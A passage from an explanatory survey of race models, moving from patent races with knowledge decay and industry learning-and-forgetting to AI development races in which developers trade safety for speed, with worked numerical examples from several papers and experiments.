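Nobody can solve this equation by hand, because V depends on both stocks and each firm's effort depends on V. Doraszelski approximated V by a sum of Chebyshev polynomials and had a computer choose their coefficients so that the Bellman equation held exactly at a grid of points. The error between those points ranged from about one ten-millionth to one ten-billionth of the prize. He also checked the slopes of V, since effort depends on them and a good approximation to a curve can have inaccurate slopes. Those errors were larger, at most about one ten-thousandth of the prize.

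To see how far the results extended, he solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters, with a depreciation rate of 0, 0.2 or 2. He discarded 3% because the errors were too large, and a further less than 1% because they contradicted some of his results. After a closer inspection, he concluded that numerical problems had caused the contradictions. That is a reasonable judgement, but the results are still patterns in a large set of computed examples, and nobody has proved them.

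### Why the leader eases off

With a large enough stock, a firm is almost certain to win, and V approaches P. The firm then has little to gain from winning sooner, and another unit of knowledge hardly improves its chances, so both terms in the formula for u₁ become small. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect because it does not depend on how the rival behaves. The follower has a lower V, so it has more to gain from a discovery.

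Whether the follower works harder than the leader depends mainly on ψ, which determines whether each additional unit of knowledge raises the hazard less than, as much as, or more than the previous one.

| Effect of knowledge on the hazard | Who works harder |
|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | Both work equally hard |
| Diminishing (ψ = 1/2), one example | The follower |
| Constant (ψ = 1), all cases kept | The follower |
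| Increasing (ψ = 2) | The follower at every unequal position in 13% of cases |

With increasing returns, a firm has a reason to build on a knowledge stock that is already large. At first this outweighs the pure knowledge effect. In Doraszelski's main example with ψ = 2, the follower is sure to work harder than the leader once their stocks total 0.6446, about 59% of their combined steady-state level. Before that, the leader may work harder. If the leader starts with half of its steady-state stock and the follower with nothing, the follower works less than the leader at first, then works harder and catches up.

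The general results show the same gradual change. In 51% of all cases, when neither firm has any knowledge, a firm would reduce its spending if it gained a little. The figure is 79% when both firms are halfway to the steady state and 83% when they reach it. Half the cases have constant returns, and in those a firm always reduces its spending as it gains knowledge. Among the cases with increasing returns, therefore, almost none show this reduction when neither firm has any knowledge, and about two-thirds show it at the steady state.

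A firm also responds to its rival's stock of knowledge. A follower with a small stock often reduces its effort as the leader moves further ahead, but a firm with enough knowledge works harder when its rival advances, even if it is behind. It does so because the race will probably end soon, so it will not have to sustain a high effort for long. A more valuable prize makes a firm more likely to work harder as its rival advances. In the example with λ = γ = ψ = 1, a firm always cuts its effort as its rival learns when the prize is 0.00435, and always raises it when the prize is a hundred times larger.

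These responses to the rival are generally weaker than a firm's response to its own stock of knowledge. When ψ is 1, total effort for a given amount of combined knowledge is therefore highest when the firms are far apart, because the follower works hard. In 74% of the cases with increasing returns, total effort is highest when the firms are level, as in the staged races.

A smaller stock can still leave a firm with a much worse chance of winning. In another example with ψ = 1, the leader begins with 150% of its steady-state stock and the follower with nothing. The follower works harder throughout and steadily closes the gap. If a discovery came immediately, there would be a 14% chance that the follower had made it. Over the whole race, the follower's chance of winning is about 28%. The leader can ease off because it loses little of its advantage by doing so. A leader can therefore be likely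 to win even if its lead is expected to disappear, provided the discovery is likely to come before the stocks converge.

The prize for coming second, L, also affects how much research the firms do. When L is zero, one firm's research lowers the other's expected payoff, and both do more than would be best for them jointly. When L equals the winner's prize, P, as it would if the loser could copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm would rather the other did the research, and both do too little.

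### What the depreciation rate changes

Subtracting the two laws of motion gives the change in the lead when the first firm is ahead:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = (u₁ − u₂) − δ(z₁ − z₂).

In Doraszelski's cases with constant returns, the follower works harder than the leader (u₁ − u₂ is negative) whether δ is 0, 0.2 or 2, so decay does not explain the follower's extra effort. Decay makes the gap between them close faster, but the gap would also shrink without it.

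Decay matters more when returns are increasing. The follower works harder than the leader at every unequal position in only 13% of those cases, but its stock grows faster than the leader's, or shrinks more slowly, at every such position in 68%. Without decay (δ = 0), a firm's stock can grow faster than its rival's only if the firm works harder. So in the 55% of cases that make up the difference, decay must be closing the gap at some positions where the leader works at least as hard as the follower.

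A higher depreciation rate lowers the steady-state stock and makes both firms approach it sooner. With depreciation, a leader that is far ahead may even let its stock shrink for a while and resume building once the follower is closer. Doraszelski found that the depreciation rate has no consistent effect on how long the race takes. A plausible reason is that faster decay leaves each firm with less knowledge, which delays the discovery, but a firm with less knowledge also eases off less, which speeds the discovery up. No general conclusion can therefore be drawn from this model about whether decay delays a dangerous technology.

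There is some evidence that followers try to catch up. Doraszelski cites research that found that high-end computer firms tried to catch up after falling behind the technological frontier, and that disk drive firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate. He also mentions the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics announced in 1998 that it would try to sequence the genome first. But he calls the research on such races sparse. Followers may also catch up because they learn from leaders, which his model leaves out, so these observations do not show that the pure knowledge effect is the cause.

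### When knowledge cannot replace effort

The most questionable part of the model is the plus sign in the hazard. It lets a firm with enough knowledge win without doing any more research. Doraszelski suggested that multiplying knowledge and effort instead might favour the leader, and Wang (2016), in *R&D, patents and innovation*, worked this out using the hazard

h = u^λ z^γ.

Suppose the exponents are both 1 and two firms have knowledge stocks of 10 and 2. An extra unit of effort adds 10 to the leader's hazard and 2 to the follower's. Under the additive formula with λ = 1, it would add 1 to each. Wang finds that when knowledge and effort are complements, the follower tries less hard to catch up and the leader has more reason to invest to stay ahead. The two versions have the same law of motion and depreciation rate, but differ in whether knowledge makes further work more productive or less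 necessary.

Wang also lets firms absorb part of each other's knowledge. Under the additive hazard, absorption gives the follower more reason to invest than the leader, because the follower has more to absorb, and so reinforces catching up. Absorption raises investment in the short run but lowers it in the long run.

Another objection is that most technological competition does not end with one discovery. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, modeled an endless race in which each firm's stock of knowledge depreciates. Each success moves a firm one step forward, and firms compete on price in the meantime. A leader Δ steps ahead earns a profit of 1 − e^(−Δ) at each moment, and a follower earns nothing. The first step of lead adds 0.63 to the leader's profit, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09.

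Without a knowledge stock, the leader always works less than the follower, but it works harder as its lead grows because a larger lead delays the next time it must compete. When Steinmetz adds the stock, leaders instead ease off as their lead grows, which lets followers catch up, and the incentive to innovate is strongest when competition is most intense. The pure knowledge effect therefore still holds in a race that goes on indefinitely. However, the hazard is still additive, so this result does not resolve Wang's objection.

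### Random depreciation and exit

In the models so far, discoveries happen at random times, but decay is predictable. Ericson and Pakes (1995), in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, built a framework in which firms enter and leave the industry, invest in research with uncertain results, and move up and down in position at random. Economists have widely used it to compute how industries evolve.

In the standard version, which Pakes and McGuire (1994) solved by computer, a firm's position is a whole number that measures how good its product is compared with what customers could buy outside the industry. Each period,

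new position = old position + success − shock.

Each period, a firm's investment either succeeds (1) or fails (0), and investing more makes success more likely. The shock is also 1 or 0. It represents an improvement in the outside alternative, so it lowers the position of every firm in the industry by the same amount. This is obsolescence, since the firms have not forgotten anything. If the shock arrives with probability 0.3, a firm needs a 30% chance of success each period to hold its position on average.

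Proportional decay takes more from the leader than from the follower, while a common shock takes the same amount from both. The shock leaves the absolute lead unchanged but can force the weaker firm out. Suppose two firms are at 5 and 2, and a firm leaves the industry if it falls to zero. Two shocks without a success leave them at 3 and 0, so the follower exits even though the lead is still 3. A new firm may enter later and would have to start from a low position.

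Ericson and Pakes also prove that the process is ergodic, meaning that over a long enough time the share of periods the industry spends in each configuration does not depend on where it began. Therefore, no firm's lead is permanent. However, the result sets no useful limit on how long a lead lasts, and a dominant firm could stay in front for more than a decade.

### Forgetting as a reason to fight

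Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, used this kind of framework for firms that learn by producing. Each sale adds a unit to a firm's know-how, which lowers its costs up to a point. In each period, a firm with e units of know-how may also lose one, with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^e. If δ is 0.05, a firm with ten units has a 40% chance of forgetting and a firm with two has a 10% chance. The leader therefore loses more know-how on average, as the leader in the research race does under proportional decay.

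Forgetting can nevertheless preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose that two firms have know-how of 10 and 8, and that costs stop falling at 15. Customers place two orders a period, each adding one unit of know-how, and the leader wins three-quarters of them. Without forgetting, the follower gains 0.5 units a period and reaches 15 after fourteen periods. From then on its costs are as low as the leader's, however much more experience the leader has. If both firms instead lose 10% of their know-how each period, the leader's know-how approaches 1.5/0.1 = 15 and the follower's approaches 0.5/0.1 = 5, so only the leader's costs fall toward the minimum.

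This calculation takes the leader's share of orders as given, but firms can win orders by cutting their prices. Forgetting gives them a reason to do so even after both have learned everything they can. A second small example shows how large this incentive is. One customer places one order each period. The firm that fills it acquires know-how, or keeps what it has. A firm with know-how that misses the order forgets with probability f. When only one firm has know-how, it wins 80% of orders and earns 1 more per period than its rival. When both have it, each wins half of the orders and they earn the same. A payoff one period later counts for 90% as much.

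| Probability of forgetting after a missed order | Share of periods in which one firm leads, in the long run | Value of leading rather than following | Value of winning an order when level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.57 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 3.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 2.70 | 1.22 |

Forgetting makes a lead less valuable, because the leader can lose it. But without forgetting, two firms that have both learned stay level forever, and an order brings only its immediate profit. If f is 0.5, a firm that wins the order has an even chance that its rival will forget and fall behind. The firm would give up as much as 1.22, more than a full period of the leader's extra earnings, to win the order instead of its rival. Customers benefit from the resulting price war, and one firm is ahead most of the time.

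Besanko and his co-authors found both effects in their much larger model. Forgetting can lead firms to price aggressively, and long-run outcomes range from a moderate lead to complete dominance by one firm. In some equilibria, prices fall sharply when the firms are nearly level, because a small advantage at that point determines who leads for a long time. In others, the leader also cuts its price when a distant follower starts to gain know-how, pushing the follower back before it becomes a threat. Besanko and Doraszelski's earlier finding about fast-depreciating capacity follows a similar logic, with factories instead of know-how.

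The same parameters can also produce several equilibria. Without forgetting, know-how can only rise, so the model can be solved backwards from the point where neither firm has anything left to learn, and Besanko and his co-authors prove that it has only one equilibrium. With forgetting, firms can return to earlier positions, so what they do now depends on how they expect to behave when they return, and different expectations can each be self-fulfilling. If the follower expects the leader to fight a price war, it has little reason to compete for orders, and the leader's resulting dominance makes the price war worthwhile. If both expect the leader to tolerate competition, the follower keeps learning, and the leader may gain too little from a price war to start one. Knowing the exact depreciation rate would therefore not be enough to predict how long a lead lasts in such an industry.

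Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found this sort of forgetting in manufacturing, using the labour that Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. The company's production experience depreciated by about 4% a month, which leaves 61% after a year and 50% after about seventeen months. In continuous time this is a δ of about 0.49 per year, between the values of 0.2 and 2 that Doraszelski used. It is several times faster than the obsolescence that Caballero and Jaffe measured in patented ideas. Because the rate comes from an assembly workforce, it is weak evidence of how quickly a research laboratory forgets.

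### Who controls the follower's learning

On its own, proportional decay narrows the gap between two firms' stocks of knowledge in both Doraszelski's research race and the industry that learns by producing. The outcomes are opposite because firms replace lost knowledge differently. In the research race, a follower adds knowledge through its own research. The leader cannot prevent this, and wants to do less research itself as its own stock grows. In the industry, firms gain know-how by filling orders, so the follower cannot learn from any order the leader takes. Because of decay, a follower that misses an order also loses some of the know-how it already had, so the leader can use decay against it by taking orders.

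The earlier example, with stocks of 10 and 8 and a decay rate of 0.1, shows how the two cases differ. If the follower can always choose to add 1 a period, its stock approaches 10 whatever the leader does. If the firms must share additions of 2 a period, every extra 0.1 that the leader wins each period raises its own steady-state stock by 1 and lowers the follower's by 1. With faster depreciation, the stocks reflect the current division sooner and the follower's past experience protects it less. Fast decay therefore helps a follower that can pay for its own learning but harms one that must compete with the leader for it.

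## AI races in which developers choose a safety level and chance decides the outcome, from 2013

In the patent-race models, a firm can at worst spend money on research and lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added the possibility that the winner's invention causes a disaster for everyone. Many later models of AI races start from this report.

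### Safety that costs speed

Each team has a fixed capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

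Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and both know it. To win, the follower has to set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower could therefore win with a safety level just under s − 0.3, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to compete if s − 0.3 is no greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is at most 0.3/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. In general, if Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, it chooses

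s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the leader in the example chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can afford complete safety. The follower never wins, but the threat that it might still makes the leader take risks.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances when µ = 2 and e = 1.

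| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners on safety, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Armstrong and colleagues defend the case of complete ignorance by saying that researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This describes developers less well once they can compare their systems on public tests.

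Public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than either alternative, and less enmity never raises the risk. A larger µ always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

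More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capabilities are private and µ is large. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. The assumption about how players compete matters at least as much as their number. Polborn (2025) used a different model and found the opposite of the usual result, with extra players reducing recklessness. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity can be an equilibrium, and the big increase in danger comes from having two competitors instead of one.

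### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance decides whether the AI causes a disaster but not who builds it, because the highest score always wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence, use a logistic contest instead. The leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

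where σ measures how much chance affects the result. A lead of 1 wins with probability 0.88 when σ is 0.5, but only 0.62 when σ is 2. As σ falls to zero the leader becomes certain to win, and as it grows the race becomes a coin toss.

This rule can be applied to the two-team example with e set to 1 and a capability difference of 0.3. Each team's safety level is subtracted from its capability before the odds are calculated. Each team's best safety level is then σ divided by its rival's chance of winning, up to a maximum of 1.

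| σ | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 82% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 58% | 6% |

A little randomness makes the race more dangerous because the follower, which takes almost no precautions, sometimes wins. Without randomness it was certain to lose, so its lack of precautions did no direct harm. With more randomness, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and both teams become much more careful. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions at σ = 0, choose a safety level of 0.2 at σ = 0.1, and complete safety at σ = 0.5.

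Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a similar conclusion for states that race to implement a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a much larger chance of victory, which corresponds to a low σ. Decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model. When states learn their rivals' capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close take fewer safety precautions.

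Which effect is larger depends on σ. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same work, simulated a case in which public information was more dangerous than private information only when σ was below about 0.17. Above that, the states did better when they knew each other's capabilities. The draft also suggests that σ in AI might depend on how progress is made. The developer with the most resources should usually win if progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, but the result should be much more random if progress depends on finding an unknown algorithm. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly to races based on known algorithms.

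The draft relaxes another assumption by letting the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous because the loser is usually the weaker side, which takes more risks, and because each side has less reason to take precautions when its safety depends partly on the other's.

### Uncertainty and the case for a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues use the logistic contest to ask when two rival states would choose to pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85. Racing gains a state 0.15 in the contest but gives it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. C can be much larger than anything a state could gain by winning, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a hated rival.

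Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time if σ is 0.1, 68% if σ is 0.2 and 57% if σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.1, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival only if C is above 1.6, and will pause against a racing rival only if C is above 8.9. If C is between these values, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. At σ = 0.5, a state does better to pause whatever its rival does and however little harm a catastrophe would do, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the 15% chance of ruining the prize.

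When one state is ahead, uncertainty affects the two differently. The next table is for a lead of 0.2.

| σ | Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Leader pauses even against a racing rival if C is above | Laggard joins a pausing leader if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.95 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.70 | 1.6 |

If C is 2 and σ is 0.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If σ is 0.2, both pause. The researchers conclude that moderate uncertainty widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational. That holds for the laggard throughout the table, but not always for the leader. When σ rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the leader has more to fear from a racing rival and needs a higher C to pause.

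Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it, and the result is about randomness in who wins. Adding a separate chance that nobody could build it would not change the thresholds unless racing itself were expensive, because the states' choices would matter only in the cases where it was possible.

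A "pause" in this model means slow, perfectly safe development. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the benefits of superintelligence safely. The model compares this with fast development, so we can learn little from it about a ban with no end date. The states also choose only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its promise. Roussel and colleagues argue from polls, expert warnings and the creation of government safety institutes that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. This may be true, but it does not show whether C is nearer to 1 or to 9.

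### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, which brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and raises the chance of doom when it arrives. The working paper also identifies a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

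In a small example of how this can happen, identical firms each spend a share x of their resources on speed. A firm's chance of arriving first is proportional to its x, and if it arrives first, the chance of doom is x. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while doom gives every firm a payoff of −0.5.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Expected payoff to each firm |
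|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 6 | 36% | −0.07 |

The critical size in this example is four. With six firms, each would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a firm that stopped while the rest carried on as before would lose its chance of the prize and still suffer from any doom they caused. Its expected payoff would fall from −0.07 to about −0.18, so it keeps racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, reports that one of them uses the same reasoning to explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while rushing to build it.

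Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. When there are few firms, more resources can reduce that chance, because firms can do more safety work while also moving faster. Above the critical size, more resources increase it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous and a crowded one safer, and a regulator who does not know the critical size would not know which to expect.

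Two other policies work through rivals' reactions. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A government project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms. Both policies depend on rivals believing the promise, and a firm that could secretly return to full speed would have good reason to do so.

Polborn also co-wrote this paper, and so has helped produce one model in which more competitors increase the danger and another in which they reduce it. Both results are valid, but anyone who cites "competition" as a cause of risk should say whether extra firms divide a fixed pool of resources, bring new resources, or simply lower each firm's chance of winning.

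### A race of many steps

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model and states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), progress builds up over many rounds. A developer that works safely advances one step per round and loses 1 unit of payoff. An unsafe developer avoids that loss and advances faster, at 1.5 steps per round in the main example. If the finish is 100 steps away, the safe developer needs 100 rounds and the unsafe one about 67.

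The developers also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may be found out in any round, and it then earns nothing from the market that round. The first to finish wins a large prize, here 10,000. An unsafe developer also risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this setback is p, the risk for a developer that always works unsafely, multiplied by the share of the developer's steps that were unsafe.

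Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than working out their best strategy. The three strategies are to always work safely, to never work safely, and to start safely and then copy whatever the rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. With p = 0.6 and 100 steps to the finish, the prize alone is worth the following per round of work to a developer.

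| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Unsafe development gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, but two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If v is the speed of unsafe development, two developers are better off both being safe when p is above 1 − 1/v, and copying favours safe development when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). When v is 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. If p is between the thresholds, developers end up unsafe although they would all gain from being safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 0.78, developers become safe without regulation. Below 0.33, speed is worth the risk to the developers themselves. The middle range grows with more than two developers, because a single unsafe one can take the prize from all the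 others.

In a very long race, the prize is too far away to matter, so payoffs depend on income from the market. Suppose unsafe work has a 50% chance of being found out in each round and p is 0.2. Two unsafe developers then average 1.2 per round, compared with 1 for two safe ones. Copying nevertheless favours safe development, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is found out. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage more risk in such cases.

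That advice depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average earnings, as Han and colleagues do. In an extension, they let a setback harm other developers in the race, but they leave out the public. If an accident also harmed the public, speed would stop being worthwhile at a lower level of risk. Their finding that good policy depends on the length of the race still holds, but their numbers are not a reliable guide to how much risk to allow.

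### People in the race

Two 2026 preprints turn this race into an experiment. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online, who played in 172 pairs. The players did not know when the race would end. In each round, a safe player earned 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. These are Han and colleagues' market payoffs when unsafe play has no chance of being found out. The player with more progress at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

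Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a loser kept its earnings however unsafe it had been. The probability of a setback followed Han and colleagues' rule, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of 60% with 90% and added the 10% version later.

The researchers expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. A standard test of risk attitudes also failed to predict participants' choices. The game's payoffs may explain the first result. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose safely, each gets 59. If one player makes a single unsafe choice and the other stays safe, the first player wins the whole prize. That player's expected payoff is about 103 when the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 when it is 90%, so the higher maximum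 hardly reduces the incentive to make one unsafe choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round on. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' choices. When a player was level with a rival and had just made a safe choice, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were 83% to 90% higher if the rival's choice had been unsafe. The exact figure depended on which other variables the analysis included. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

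The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, so a player who was behind was more likely to take risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and say they do not show causation, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

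They interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player could behave this way without fear. A player who expects to lose has no setback to worry about and earns at least 1.4 more per round by being unsafe. A real developer that fell behind might still cause an accident and suffer the consequences, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily followers take risks.

The result is compatible with the patent-race models, though it looks like the reverse of their discouraged follower, who does less research after falling behind. Effort costs money in those models, while unsafe development in the experiment carries no penalty until the end. A lagging company could cut both its research budget and its safety checks.

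Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated four strategies, the three from Han and colleagues' model and one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When selection was strong, the most successful strategy was to always be unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, to start unsafe and then copy when it was 60%, and to start safe and then copy when it was 90%. The simulation matched the participants best when selection was weak and players often tried other strategies. Copying can therefore produce overall behavior similar to the participants', but many other rules might too.

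### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the same game at the same three risk levels, and extended it to groups of three, four and five. It tested seven models through an online service. All players chose before seeing the others' moves, and a separate program kept score. The study also varied the instructions, for example by describing a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, or as believing that rivals do better when they all hold back.

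Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers asked 41 short questions to check whether the models understood the rules, the payoffs and the current state of the race. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate an expected payoff. Giving it the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for its answers, could change its later choices even though the game was the same. An unsafe choice may therefore come from a misunderstanding or from the wording rather than from a view about risk.

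Falling behind did not affect all the models in the same way. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development responded differently to the risk level, to a rival's previous move and to their own position. In the larger groups, the link between a player's rank and its unsafe choices varied with the model and with the description of the executive. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less unsafe. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory and limit them to the models, instructions and settings they tested.

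A larger group has more rivals but also less money for each safe company, so a difference between group sizes would not show the effect of competition alone. The market is worth 4 per round however many companies share it, and safe development costs each company 1. If all the companies are safe, each earns a profit of 1 per round in a group of two, breaks even in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five.

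### What permanent progress does to the race

In the race that Han and colleagues designed, a company never loses progress. If it is caught making an unsafe choice, it loses a round's income but keeps its progress, and even a setback wipes out its earnings without moving it back during the race. One unsafe choice puts a company half a step ahead, and if both companies are safe from then on, it keeps that lead until the end. Its rival can cancel the lead only by making an unsafe choice too, which is one reason why unsafe choices can spread from one company to the other.

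The early advantage from that choice lasts, but the risk shrinks as the race goes on, because the chance of a setback depends on the share of rounds that were unsafe. If the maximum risk is 60%, a single unsafe choice gives a 12% chance of a setback in a five-round race and a 3% chance in a twenty-round race. For some shortcuts the reverse is more realistic, since a flaw that a developer builds into a system early may remain there while rivals catch up with its capability.

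Suppose instead that progress decayed by 10% per round. A half-step lead from the first of nine rounds would shrink to about 0.22 by the end. If the player in front always won, that lead would still secure the whole prize, so decay alone would not remove the temptation to take risks. But decay would make it more valuable for a rival to respond. A rival that made its own unsafe choice one round later would move ahead, because the first player's extra half-step would have shrunk to 0.45, whereas with permanent progress the rival would only draw level. Late risks would count for more than early ones, and players who did not know when the race would end would have to keep taking risks to stay in front.

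If the winner were partly random, decay would also reduce the reward for taking an early risk. In a logistic contest with σ = 0.5, a developer with a half-step lead wins 73% of the time. After eight rounds of decay, that lead wins only 61% of the time.

Decay gives a developer less reason to cut corners early in the race, but it could also make the leader less cautious at the end. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead. If a lead of 0.3 halved before the leader chose its safety level, and enmity (e) was 1, that level would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the chance of disaster would rise from 70% to 85%.

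## Choosing when to deploy while safety builds up and the prize fluctuates, 2022 to 2025

The developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how careful to be, but not when to act. A real developer can also wait, which gives it time to learn how to use a technology safely but risks letting a rival deploy first.

### What a state learns by waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it never moves down. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level.

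The chance of disaster depends on the margin between what a state knows and what it deploys. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version at high risk, or a weaker level-1 version, which it understands better, at low risk. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The same knowledge makes a state both more capable and safer, so there is no separate safety stock.

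If a disaster happens, each state's payoff is −1. Otherwise, the winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the enmity between the two states. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

### Why better safety can invite more risk

In one example in the draft, enmity is 0.3 and the chance of moving up a level is 25% each period. Suppose both states have reached level 2. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 45% chance of winning each time a state deploys it. The stronger version nearly always either wins or causes a disaster.

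If the stronger version has a 22% chance of disaster, the safest equilibrium is for both states to deploy the weaker one, and the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. If researchers reduce the 22% to 20%, each state prefers the stronger version, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 21%. Researchers would have to reduce the stronger version's risk to about 8% to bring the overall chance back to 9%.

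Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They find a similar pattern when one state is behind. In the same example, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits unless it catches up. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and both states deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up.

The size of these jumps depends partly on how few versions the states can choose from. The result also assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. At a risk of 22%, both states deploying the stronger version is also an equilibrium, because a state that held back would usually lose to its rival. The states therefore hold back from deploying a dangerous technology only if each expects the other to do the same.

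Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it over a more powerful one. This advice applies less when the states are bitter enemies, because they are more likely to be using their most powerful versions already. In that case, any safety improvement reduces the danger.

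### The laggard that still has a chance

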